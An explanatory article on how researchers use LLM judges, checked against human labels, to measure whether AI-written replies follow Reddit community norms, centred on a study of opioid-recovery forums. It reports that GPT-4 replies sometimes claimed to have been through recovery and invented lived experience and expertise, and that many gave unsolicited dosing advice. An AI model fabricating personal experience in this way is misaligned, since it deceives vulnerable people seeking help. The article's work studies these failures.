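# Using human-validated LLM judges to measure whether AI-generated content follows community norms

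## What is a community norm, and what is an LLM judge?

A community norm is a shared expectation about how members of a community should behave or write. On Reddit, a discussion site with more than a million separate forums ("subreddits"), volunteer moderators remove comments that break their forum's norms, and members vote comments up or down. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a growing share of the text in such forums has come from AI systems, and researchers have begun to measure how often that text follows the norms of the community it appears in. There is usually too much text for people to read, so researchers instruct a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to label each text as conforming or not. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Researchers compare a sample of its labels with labels from people. The conformity rate is the share of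 texts that follow a given norm, either as the judge labels them or as people would.

Communities have practical reasons to care about AI-written posts. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed fifteen moderators of subreddits that restrict such posts. The moderators worried about inaccurate or off-topic content, the loss of human contact, and more work for moderators. Lloyd and colleagues' crawl of Reddit's rules in the summer of 2023 found that only 4% of subreddits had a rule about AI, compared with 20% of the largest 1% of subreddits.

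### Written and unwritten norms

In *Beyond the FAQ*, Burnett and Bonnici (2003) examined two newsgroups on Usenet, a discussion network older than the web, and divided the groups' norms into explicit and implicit. Explicit norms are those the community has written down, for example in an FAQ that sets out the group's purpose and rules. Implicit norms emerge from day-to-day interaction, and members follow and enforce them without writing them down.

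Explicit norms are easy to collect on Reddit because subreddits post their rules publicly. *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studied 100,000 subreddits and found that rules depend on each forum's context, though they share features across the site. But posted rules leave a lot out. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) reports that about half of subreddits have no written rules. It also notes that moderators sometimes turn an expectation they have been enforcing quietly into a posted rule, so an implicit norm can become explicit over time.

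For example, *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) studied five subreddits about recovery from opioid use. The posted rules cover self-promotion but not the expectation that a reply should give the person some hope. The researchers inferred this expectation from comments that members had upvoted, and also found it in earlier literature.

Removed comments are also evidence of implicit norms. Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected about 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier, a small program that learns from examples, to predict whether its moderators would remove a given comment. They then ran all the comments through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed the comments deleted from the other subreddits. They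 grouped the subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, sorted each group's comments by topic, and had three annotators work out which norm the comments in each topic seemed to violate.

This gave 8 "macro" norms that hold across most of Reddit, 21 "meso" norms that groups of subreddits share, and 15 "micro" norms of single subreddits. Racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks and abuse of moderators are violations almost everywhere. Attempts at jokes are a violation in a group of 22 subreddits that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians. Explaining a discovery with half-remembered high-school science is a violation specific to r/askscience.

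The levels are somewhat rough estimates. A norm counts as macro if at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal, so the label is based on predictions, not on what moderators actually did in each subreddit. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, averaging 71.4% on the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity (both defined below). For 32 of the 100 topics, the annotators could not say what the norm was. The method also misses any norm that nobody breaks, because it leaves no removed comments. The levels overlap too, since a norm against comments that only say thanks appears both in groups of subreddits and in single ones. But the broad finding does not depend on the exact counts, and it means that a criterion that suits most of Reddit can be wrong for r/askscience.

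### Three things that "following the norm" can mean

A researcher who reports that a text follows a norm may mean that it obeys a written rule, that it resembles what community members usually post, or that members approve of that kind of text. Chandrasekharan and colleagues draw on an older distinction between descriptive norms, which concern how others act in a similar situation, and injunctive norms, which concern the behavior that the group values.

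Moderators of r/AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum, removed comments that linked to Wikipedia to support an argument, although no written rule prohibited them. These comments were common enough to form a recognizable theme among the removals. A judge given only the posted rules would label such a comment as conforming, and comparing the comment with what members post might well give the same result, even though the moderators did not want it.

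Community approval is hard to define because voters and moderators can favor different things. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) took 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, name the qualities that made each one popular. In the 2016 data, humor was among those qualities in all 80 subreddits, including r/science, which belongs to the group whose moderators remove jokes. The data on upvoted comments and the data on removals cover nearly the same months.

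Selection probably explains some of this conflict. Goyal and colleagues left out comments that moderators had removed, so their sample includes only jokes that moderators allowed, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that the removed jokes were failed ones. The model's labels are also imperfect. Two annotators checked 160 comments from the 2022 data and found that 77% of the qualities the model had named were present. Even so, researchers could write opposite instructions for a judge depending on whether they infer the norm on humor from votes or from removals.

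One way to deal with this is to measure behavior and approval separately. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to place a comment on a scale, such as very serious to very sarcastic, and another to predict the comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes). Plotting predicted score against sarcasm gives a curve whose peak marks the amount of sarcasm the community likes best. The idea goes back to a 1966 model of social norms by the social scientist Jay Jackson. The curves differ even between closely related forums. For example, r/askscience has a much stronger preference for very supportive comments than its spin-off r/shittyaskscience does. If norms work like this, a text can have too much of a quality as well as too little, and a judge that answers only yes or no draws a cutoff somewhere along the curve.

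### What an LLM judge is

An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to label or score a text by a stated criterion. The instructions (the "prompt") name and define the norm, may include a few worked examples, and specify the form of the answer, such as 1 for a reply that conforms and 0 for one that does not. To measure a new norm, researchers write new instructions and do not need to train the model for the task, whereas each of the 2018 classifiers had to be trained on thousands of removed comments from its own subreddit.

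*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which tests how dependable LLM judges are, gives the usual reason for using one, that human evaluation is of high quality but expensive and difficult to scale. In the opioid-recovery study, Mittal and colleagues had 17,341 posts from people seeking help, AI-written replies to them, and 21 norms to check. With one reply per post, that comes to about 364,000 yes-or-no labels. At a minute each, one person would need some 6,000 hours, or roughly three working years. People labeled 50 replies for each norm, and the judge labeled the rest.

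Researchers were measuring norm violations on this scale before LLM judges existed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes a pipeline trained on the same collection of removed comments. Its classifiers caught 99% of macro norm violations but also raised false alarms. Crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) then checked a sample of the classifiers' decisions. Machines and people divide the work in much the same way today.

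The term "LLM-as-a-judge" dates from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had tried the approach in an earlier blog post, and other groups had used it too, but nobody had studied it systematically. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key, so they showed GPT-4 two answers to the same question and asked which was better. It agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also described judges that grade a single answer, and judges that receive a reference solution to grade against. Measuring a conformity rate requires a judge that grades one reply at a time, because it involves deciding whether each reply conforms rather than which of two is better.

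The 80% figure is now out of date, because GPT-4 is several generations old. It also doesn't measure how well a model judges norms. A model can be good at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer and still be poor at telling whether a reply counts as prescriptive advice in a forum about methadone, so an LLM judge of norms needs to be tested on norms.

### Comparing the judge with people

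In human validation, researchers test the LLM judge by having people label a sample of the texts it has labeled, then comparing the two sets of labels. The human label that the researchers treat as correct is called the gold label, although people also disagree with each other about norms.

Suppose a gardening forum expects anyone who recommends a plant to ask about the local climate first. An LLM judge and a panel of members each label the same 100 AI-written replies.

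| | People: conforms | People: does not conform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: conforms | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Judge: does not conform | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge and the panel agree on 82 replies, the 76 and the 6. The 14 replies that the judge passed and the panel failed are false positives. The 4 that the judge failed and the panel passed are false negatives.

In a study by Mittal and colleagues, the judge for the norm "share lived experience" produced false positives when it accepted replies that merely said "I completely understand your frustration". The judge for the norm against prescriptive guidance produced a false negative when it rejected a reply that mentioned a dose of 60 mg, although the reply was only repeating the dose in the original post.

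Three measures come straight from the table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the texts the judge labels as conforming, the share that people also label so | 76 / 90 = 0.84 |
| Sensitivity (also called recall) | Of the texts people label as conforming, the share that the judge also labels so | 76 / 80 = 0.95 |
| Specificity | Of the texts people label as non-conforming, the share that the judge also labels so | 6 / 20 = 0.30 |

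Anyone who saw only the precision and the sensitivity would think well of this judge. Yet it catches fewer than a third of the replies that break the norm, and it puts the conformity rate at 90% where the panel puts it at 80%. (Formulas exist for correcting such a rate once the judge's error rates are known.)

Raw agreement, 82% here, is no better as a guide. A "judge" that labeled every reply as conforming, without reading any of them, would agree with the panel 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. It is

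κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, if both sides kept their overall shares of each label but handed the labels out at random. In the example, the judge says "conforms" 90% of the time and the panel 80%, so by chance both would say it for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the replies. Both would say "does not conform" for 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. That makes p_e = 0.74, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which is exactly where the judge that passes everything ends up.

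The gap between raw agreement and kappa is also large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, including leading models from spring 2026, on the chatbot comparisons that Zheng and colleagues had introduced. Raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance may not explain the whole gap. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and Norman and colleagues exclude comparisons that people called ties when they compute raw agreement. But raw agreement is especially misleading for norms that nearly every text follows. Mittal and colleagues' judge rated 98.76% of replies as following the norm against self-promotion. If that figure is about right, a judge that passed every reply without reading it would agree with people almost 99% of the time, but its kappa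 would be zero.

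## How does one such study work from start to finish?

A March 2026 study of opioid-recovery forums by Mittal and colleagues covers the whole method, and its appendix documents most of the steps. The researchers took posts from people asking for help and had one model, GPT-4, write a reply to each. They compiled a list of norms, had a second model, Llama-3, label every reply against each norm, and compared a small sample of those labels with their own. The resulting percentages describe the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023, so they are a poor guide to how current models behave.

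### The posts and the replies

The 17,341 posts come from Reddit-QA, an existing dataset of questions about opioid use disorder. Many of the people asking take methadone or buprenorphine (sold as Suboxone, and called "subs" in the forums), medications that hold off withdrawal and cravings. One asks whether anybody regrets choosing methadone over quitting outright, and another asks how to get through a drug test while taking it. Bad advice about a dose could injure someone, so the content of replies matters more in these forums than in most.

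Mittal and colleagues generated the AI replies themselves, by sending each post to GPT-4 with a short prompt, rather than collecting AI-written replies that members had already posted. In the prompt, they told the model that it was familiar with online health communities, gave the subreddit's name and description, and asked for an appropriate response that could help the poster there. They did not include the subreddit's rules or any of the norms on their list.

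The researchers know that an AI wrote all 17,341 replies, whereas with real Reddit comments they would first have had to work out which ones came from an AI. But these replies differ somewhat from the ones a forum would receive, because nobody filtered them. A person who uses a chatbot to answer a stranger's post may ask for something shorter, edit the result, or throw it away if it looks wrong. Asking for a reply that would fit on a subreddit may also have led the model to write like a member, and in some replies GPT-4 claimed to have been through recovery itself.

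Repeating the experiment exactly is now difficult. *Deprecation notice* (2026), an email from OpenAI that a user copied to the company's developer forum, gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for this version of GPT-4. By mid-November the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, where OpenAI recommends GPT-6 generation models as replacements for other old language models. Anyone can still run the same prompt on a newer model, which would arguably be more useful. Mittal and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the most capable text-generation model available at the time, and they list relying on a single model as one of the study's limitations.

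### Where the norms came from

The researchers gathered norms from the subreddits' posted rules, from votes on comments and from earlier research.

The researchers grouped the five subreddits' 42 posted rules by theme into six categories. Members should not give prescriptive guidance, meaning unsolicited advice on doses, treatment regimens or ways of taking a drug. They should not promote anything or encourage the sale or exchange of drugs. They should respect anonymity, avoid stigmatizing language and give support that fits what the person asked for.

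To identify the implicit norms, coders read 50 posts together with comments that members had voted up or down, and worked out what might explain the difference. Under the post about regretting methadone, a popular comment came from someone who had once been homeless and now had an apartment, four cats and a dog. The coders noted that it shared lived experience, countered the stigma around methadone and gave hope. They noted that an unpopular comment under the same post, "Yes, biggest mistake of my life," reinforced stigma and gave little information.

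The two comments differ in length, tone and what they say about methadone, and the votes don't show which of these differences mattered. Members may have been voting mainly on what the comments said about methadone. Unpopular comments also included lived experience. One commenter described taking Suboxone for five years and then quitting, but called long-term use a weakness, and the coders classified this as venting. So the forums seem to welcome personal experience when it helps the person asking, which is a narrower norm than its short name, "share lived experience", suggests. The definition does include the words "to provide support", but the judge has to decide when a story does that.

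The researchers searched the ACM Digital Library, Google Scholar and Web of Science for articles published between January 2008 and August 2025 that combined terms for implicit norms, for providing support and for online health communities. They kept 61 articles and extracted norms from them.

The articles support some norms much better than others. Seventeen mention sharing lived experience, but only one, a study of a peer counseling platform, mentions "reflect", the expectation that a reply should paraphrase the person's thoughts or feelings back to them. Neither the posted rules nor the voted comments yielded this norm. Other articles concern breast cancer, dementia, postpartum depression or weight loss. The list therefore mixes the norms of these five subreddits with norms that researchers have found in health communities in general. GPT-4 scored about 81% on "reflect", but the study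 did not establish whether people in a methadone forum want their feelings paraphrased back to them.

Mittal and colleagues tested 21 of the 25 norms in the full inventory. They left out being accountable for the support one gives, remembering recent interactions, building long-term trust and keeping up an exchange over time. A single reply to a single post gives little evidence about any of these.

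### How the judge worked

The judge was Llama-3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its weights are public, so other researchers can still run it, unlike the model that wrote the replies. Mittal and colleagues set its temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely one. This makes the labels nearly repeatable but not more accurate, because a judge that mistakes one kind of reply for another will repeat the mistake.

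The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each norm and call the results 21 judges, although all of them use the same model. The appendix contains the prompt for "use coded language", the norm of using the community's own vocabulary. The other prompts follow a similar template.

The prompt gives the model the role of an expert annotator who must decide whether a response to a help-seeking post conforms to one norm. It defines the norm as the use of terms that seem normal in an online health community but people may not use offline. Examples include "WD" (withdrawal), "CT" (cold turkey), "subs", "oxy", "clean", "dirty", "abuse", "user" and "addict". A reply that contains any such term conforms. Five worked examples follow, three conforming and two not, each with its label and a short reason. The prompt ends with a reminder to assess only this norm and to return a 1 or a 0 and a rationale.

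This definition is concrete enough to apply easily, but it limits what the 80.42% conformity rate for this norm shows. People also use "user" and "abuse" offline, so a reply that mentions "substance abuse" in a clinical tone could pass on that phrase alone. The rate is best read as the share of replies in which the judge found at least one word of this kind. It doesn't show that four in five replies sounded like they came from a member.

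The list of terms also clashes with another norm. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse identifies "addict", "clean" and "user" as stigmatizing, so a reply can satisfy "use coded language" with a word that counts against it under "combat stigma". Because each judge evaluates only one norm, neither label records the conflict. Using separate judges does prevent a negative assessment on one norm from influencing the label for the next within the same answer.

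The order of the output may also matter. The prompt includes an instruction to think step by step, but its output format puts the label before the rationale. A language model generates text in order, so if this one followed the format, it produced the label before writing the rationale. The rationale therefore couldn't have prevented a labeling error, though it could help the researchers understand one.

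The judge ran the prompts on each reply one after another, scoring the reply 1 for each norm it followed and 0 for each it didn't. A norm's conformity rate was the share of replies that scored 1. The rate for "avoid prescriptive guidance" was 65.01%, so the judge found prescriptive guidance in roughly 6,000 of the 17,341 replies.

### The human check

Mittal and colleagues chose the 50 replies for each norm at random. Two authors, both graduate students who had worked with data from online health communities, labeled each reply by hand. A third annotator, with expertise in substance use research and social computing, reviewed their labels, resolved disagreements and set the gold label. The annotators used the same definitions and examples as the judge, so a high score means that the judge applied the researchers' definition much as the researchers did. Forum members did not take part in the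 labeling and might have labeled some replies differently.

Here are the results for 14 of the 21 norms, from the highest conformity rate to the lowest.

| Norm | Conformity rate (judge's labels) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid self-promotion | 98.76% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Avoid financial exchange or sourcing of products | 96.24% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Respect anonymity | 94.37% | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
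| Avoid information overload | 85.24% | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Use coded language | 80.42% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Validate, affirm, normalize | 75.03% | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Combat stigma | 71.16% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Avoid prescriptive guidance | 65.01% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Instill hope | 60.27% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Support matching | about 60% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reduce isolation | 39.03% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
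| Identify as a trusted expert | 35.18% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Share lived experience | 30.02% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Cite sources | 5.14% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Mittal and colleagues write that nearly 40% of replies failed the support matching norm, and they describe how those replies failed. That puts the conformity rate at about 60%. At least one copy of their results table lists 85.06% instead, but this is probably a copying error, because the same copy also lists 85.06% for "personalize support".

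The judges for "instill hope" and "support matching" had the highest F1 scores, both 0.95. The judge for "cite sources" had the lowest, at 0.70, and the judge for "share lived experience" was next at 0.71. This order is surprising, because deciding whether a reply meets a stranger's emotional needs sounds much harder than noticing whether it mentions a source.

Part of the explanation may be that so few replies conform to "cite sources". At a rate of 5.14%, a random sample of 50 would contain two or three conforming replies, and a single mistake on one would change the score a lot. For the norm against self-promotion, violations are rare instead. If the judge's estimate of 98.76% conformity is about right, 50 random replies contain fewer than one violation on average and have about an even chance of containing none, so an F1 of 0.94 is very weak evidence that the judge can catch self-promotion.

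The scores themselves are also not quite what they seem. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published F1 for "avoid prescriptive guidance" is 0.74, lower than both the precision (0.77) and the recall (0.75). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so for a single class of replies it would lie between them, at 0.76, and the gap is too large for rounding to explain. The same is true of "reduce isolation". The published figures must therefore be averages over two classes. The researchers, or their software, evidently calculated all three measures once for the conforming replies and once for the non-conforming ones, and then averaged each measure.

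The judge for the gardening forum in the previous section shows what this does.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming replies | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Non-conforming replies | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average, both classes counting equally | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Average, weighted by the size of each class | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The weighted averages look respectable, although this judge misses 70% of the violations. In the opioid study, the judge for "use appropriate communication strategies" has scores of 0.82, 0.80 and 0.80, nearly the same as those in the last row. It may be far better than the gardening judge, but the published numbers don't rule out that it is just as bad.

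The researchers don't state in the appendix which kind of average they used. Recall weighted by class size equals the share of labels that are correct, which for 50 replies must be an even number of hundredths, such as 0.74 or 0.76. But 15 of the 21 published recalls are an odd number of hundredths, such as 0.75 and 0.95. So the researchers either weighted the two classes equally or calculated the scores from a number of replies other than 50. Either way, the published precision and recall differ from precision and sensitivity as defined in the previous section, so a reader can't use them directly in a formula that requires those measures.

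A table of counts for each norm, like the one for the gardening forum, would have removed the doubt. Mittal and colleagues do not report Cohen's kappa or count the errors in each direction. *The Culture Within* (2026), which used two LLM judges to label whether models' responses fit documented cultural norms, reports both. Kappa was 0.72 for one judge and 0.73 for the other, and in about 86% of the disagreements the judge was stricter than the human annotator.

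### What the conformity rates show

GPT-4 did best on the norms against self-promotion, financial exchange, and asking for or sharing personal details. All three come from posted rules, and Mittal and colleagues suggest the model follows such rules well because they were probably in its training data.

That may be part of it, but it doesn't explain the results for the other posted rules as well. The ban on prescriptive guidance is also a posted rule, and the judge found violations in 35% of replies. There are also rules about stigma and about matching support to the person's needs, with conformity rates of 71% and about 60%. A simpler explanation is that the top three norms forbid things that a chatbot rarely has reason to do when answering a question about withdrawal. For example, a reply that never mentions money conforms to the rule about money. But posters often seemed to want prescriptive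 guidance, and many replies recommended specific doses or a schedule for tapering off. One suggested cutting down by 10 or 20 mg at a time.

In some support-matching failures, the reply ignored that a poster had said they weren't interested in an option, or addressed a side topic instead of the main concern. In others, it gave information to someone who wanted comfort. These replies overlapped with the 15% that the judge labeled as overloading a distressed person with detail.

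The rate for citing sources, 5.14%, is the lowest in the study, and even the replies that passed were mostly vague, referring for example to research in a reputed journal without naming the journal. The rate is hard to interpret because the norm applies when a reply gives knowledge-based guidance, but the rate is a share of all replies, including those that only offer sympathy and have nothing to cite. The appendix excerpts five popular comments, and none of the excerpts contains a citation either. The study has no conformity rates for comments written by people, so it can't show whether GPT-4 follows this or any other norm less often than members do.

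For some norms, it isn't clear that a higher rate of conformity would be better. The judge found that 30% of GPT-4's replies followed the norm "share lived experience", but GPT-4 has never taken Suboxone, so it made those experiences up. It also invented its claims to expertise. The judge only checked whether a reply disclosed an experience, so fabricated ones counted.

### Where the judges went wrong

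Mittal and colleagues reviewed the replies where the judge disagreed with the gold label and described seven kinds of error. They gave examples but did not report how many errors were of each kind.

In several of these cases, the judge seems to have reacted to a surface feature of the reply. It sometimes gave a 0 for "avoid information overload" to replies that were merely long. The annotators disagreed because the poster had asked for detail or the situation called for it. The reply that repeated the poster's 60 mg dose is a similar case, since replies that mention a dose in milligrams often give advice.

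First-person phrases like "I completely understand your frustration" caused errors in the other direction, leading the judges for "share lived experience" and "identify as a trusted expert" to pass replies they should have failed. The judge for "validate, affirm, normalize" sometimes failed replies that did validate the poster, when the validation was a short phrase at the start. One of these replies included "I can understand your frustration", which is almost the same sentence that the other two judges wrongly accepted.

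Two errors involved vocabulary. The judge for "combat stigma" wrongly failed a reply that pushed back against the stigma around quitting "cold turkey", probably because the model misinterpreted the term as used in these forums. The judge for "use simple language" passed replies that used "exacerbate" or "co-occurring mental health conditions" without explanation, although the annotators considered these terms too difficult for some readers. Such terms are common in a large language model's training data, which may make the model a poor judge of whether they are difficult for people who rarely see them, but the study did not test this explanation.

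When the judge fails long but appropriate replies, it lowers the published 85% rate for "avoid information overload", and when it counts sympathy as experience, it raises the 30% rate for "share lived experience". The size of each effect depends on how common the error is among all 17,341 replies.

The remaining error concerns anonymity, and it is less clearly a mistake by the judge. GPT-4 had asked a poster to say more about how long they had been using drugs. The judge labeled the reply as respecting anonymity, but the annotators labeled it as a violation because such a question might lead people to reveal who they are. Yet the length of someone's drug use doesn't identify them, and asking about it can be good practice. In the last step of the study, three authors with clinical expertise read the validation replies again to look for harm. One of their complaints was that GPT-4 gave specific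 advice based on guesses when it could have asked clarifying questions.

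## How is a norm put into a form that a model can judge?

A question about someone's drug use may or may not count as a threat to their anonymity, depending on what the norm covers. Researchers settle such points when they choose a source for the norm, phrase the question for the judge and pick a model to answer it. Each choice can change the label a reply gets, and therefore the conformity rate.

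Suppose the gardening forum has the rule "be civil", and an AI replies to someone with a dying cactus, "You have no idea how much water a cactus needs. Leave it dry until spring, and ask a moderator to pin the care guide." The advice may be fine, but the tone is a bit rude. Several reasonable ways of setting up the judge would give this reply different labels.

### Rule text

The posted rule is the easiest source to obtain, and it carries the authority of the moderators who wrote it. But many rules leave much to the judge's interpretation. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), which tracks subreddit rules from 2011 to 2023, found safety rules ranging from "Do not post users' personal information" to "don't be a dick". Three people who sorted a sample of rules into categories agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.65.

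A judge that receives only the words "be civil" has to use its own idea of civility, so it could label the cactus reply either way. r/santamonica asks members to disagree "gracefully without personal attacks". Under that rule, the label depends on whether "you have no idea" counts as an attack. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), Reddit's Rules Hub now uses AI for this kind of interpretation, judging whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rules, and Reddit tested it in over 700 communities.

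Adding the rule text doesn't always help a model predict what moderators do. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) asked ChatGPT which comments moderators had removed in 97 subreddits. ChatGPT's average F1 was 0.70 with only the subreddit's name and 0.68 with the rules. Both scores are close to the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging every comment, since moderators had removed half the comments in the test data.

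Kim and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT already recognizes common violations such as insults and spam, and that the written rules often don't give the criteria for the rest. That is plausible, but they also asked ChatGPT different questions in their two prompts. In one they asked whether moderators will delete the comment, and in the other whether the rules prohibit it. Although the average doesn't show it, the rules raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball and from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games. Small classifiers trained on each forum's own removals reached 0.82 and 0.85, so the removals contained much information that the rules left out.

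### Past removals

Kim and colleagues' main aim was to extract the criteria behind those removals in a form that people can read. They took the removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected, added ordinary comments from late 2016, and trained one model per subreddit. During training, a program cuts each comment at random into a phrase and the remainder. The model scores the two pieces separately and has to predict the moderators' decision from the sum:

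p = softmax(s(phrase) + s(remainder))

The function s gives each piece of a comment one number for "removed" and one for "kept", and softmax turns the two totals into probabilities. Because the model learns to score pieces, it can later score a phrase on its own. The researchers ran every subreddit's model on the same list of phrases, which gave them a table with a score from 0 to 1 for each phrase in each subreddit.

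Phrases carried much of the information, but not all of it. The models had an F1 of 0.80 when they scored a comment in two pieces, nearly the same as a standard classifier that saw the whole comment (0.81). When they averaged the scores of three-word fragments, F1 fell to 0.69.

The table shows that the form incivility takes differs between communities. The word "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, against an average of 0.56, because members there used it to accuse each other of being Russian spies. Kim and colleagues also grouped phrases whose scores rose and fell together across subreddits. Nine of the groups were kinds of personal attack, and six of those are below. The scores come from data with equal numbers of removed and kept comments. The last column roughly estimates what they would be if moderators removed 5% of all comments, which is more realistic, by multiplying the odds by 5/95.

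| Kind of attack | Example phrase | Average score | Implied removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intelligence insults | "you are a moron" | 0.84 | 22% |
| Behavioral mockery | "you are a hypocrite" | 0.78 | 16% |
| Dismissive commands | "this is stupid" | 0.71 | 11% |
| Identity questioning | "you must be a" | 0.64 | 9% |
| Boundary-crossing advice | "let it go" | 0.57 | 7% |
| Competence undermining | "you have no idea" | 0.56 | 6% |

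The groups overlap a good deal, and a language model suggested their names, but the range is still wide enough to matter. "Be civil" covers both insults, which moderators often remove, and condescension, which they rarely remove. On this evidence, the opening of the cactus reply would barely raise its chance of removal.

The word "mod" is a bigger problem for the reply. Its score averaged 0.68 and was above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mention a mod without criticizing anyone, and 16 of 60 subreddit models flagged all 50. The models had probably learned that people who mention moderators are usually complaining about them.

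Actual removals give this some support. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that mention a "mod". But 90% becomes about 32% under the conversion used above, so moderators in many of these subreddits may well leave most such comments up. A judge that learns from removals can therefore reject the cactus reply because of its most harmless clause.

A researcher can also show the judge past decisions. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) mainly tests whether examples help a model that already has the full list of rules. Mazzoni and Failla gave two models the five most similar earlier comments, each with its decision. Both models return a choice or a probability instead of writing text. The examples helped one model, Jev, pick the violated rule. They often changed how frequently the other model, Laya,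 flagged comments without making it better at telling violations from acceptable comments. In a measurement study, that would change the conformity rate without good reason.

*Case as Judge* (2026) relies more heavily on examples. Its system keeps a library of decided cases and labels a new post by a vote among similar cases, so changing the policy means editing the library. This suits a rule like "be civil", since moderators may find it easier to decide fifty cases than to define civility, but a new forum has no decided cases to put in the library.

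### Votes

Votes record both approval and disapproval, but a member who downvotes the cactus reply may dislike its tone or disagree with its advice on watering. Park and colleagues try to separate such causes with VALUESCOPE, a system they built to find how much of a quality a community likes best.

It starts with a scale. Instead of asking a model how polite a comment is, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of comments and say which was more polite, then trained a small model to make the same comparisons. A comment's position on the scale is its win rate:

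position = number of other comments it beats / (n − 1)

where n is the number of comments in the set. A comment that is more polite than three of four others gets 0.75. If the comparisons are right, the scale preserves the true order. But a comment's position depends on what else is in the set, so a reply could count as polite among comments on stock trading and rude among comments on science.

A second model predicts a comment's vote score from its text, the title of the post and the time. Averaging the predictions within each band of the scale gives what Jackson called the return potential, the approval a person can expect for behaving to that degree:

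return potential of a band = sum of predicted scores in the band / number of comments in the band

If polite comments are also better informed than rude ones, members may be rewarding the information rather than the politeness. To control for this, Park and colleagues had Llama-3 rewrite each comment at five levels of one quality while keeping its content, and compared the rewrites with the original. In their illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5, so the 3-point increase is attributed to the added formality.

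In three politics subreddits, predicted approval barely changed between formal and neutral comments but fell steeply as comments became more casual. A single instruction to "be formal" would not capture this pattern, because members seem to object to informality more than they reward formality.

Nobody voted on the rewrites, so their approval is only a prediction. The model that made it ranked pairs of real comments correctly 73.9% of the time. Expert annotators thought a person had written 50% of the rewrites and 81% of the originals. The model learned from votes on ordinary comments, so it may not reflect any dislike members have for text that sounds like AI, which is a serious gap for anyone measuring AI-written posts.

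The cactus reply might be less polite than the forum's ideal but still have a positive predicted score. It would then fail if the researcher sets the cutoff near ideal politeness, and pass if any net approval is enough.

### A yes-or-no label or a score

An LLM judge can also grade conformity directly. The largest example is *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024), which studied Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers that each set their own rules. It used six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to score 50,800 posts. Each model saw all the rules of the post's server, about seven on average, and gave a score from 0 ("totally non-compliant") to 5 ("totally compliant"), a one-sentence reason and a suggestion for improvement.

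All six models gave 5 more often than any other score, and Llama-3 gave hardly anything else. La Cava and Tagarelli think this is because administrators had already dealt with many bad posts. Agreement among the six models was only 0.253 by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters). That figure somewhat understates their agreement, since it counts a 4 against a 5 as complete disagreement. The prompt may also have caused some confusion, because it describes 1 as the lowest score but then lists 0 as an option. Only one model ever used 0.

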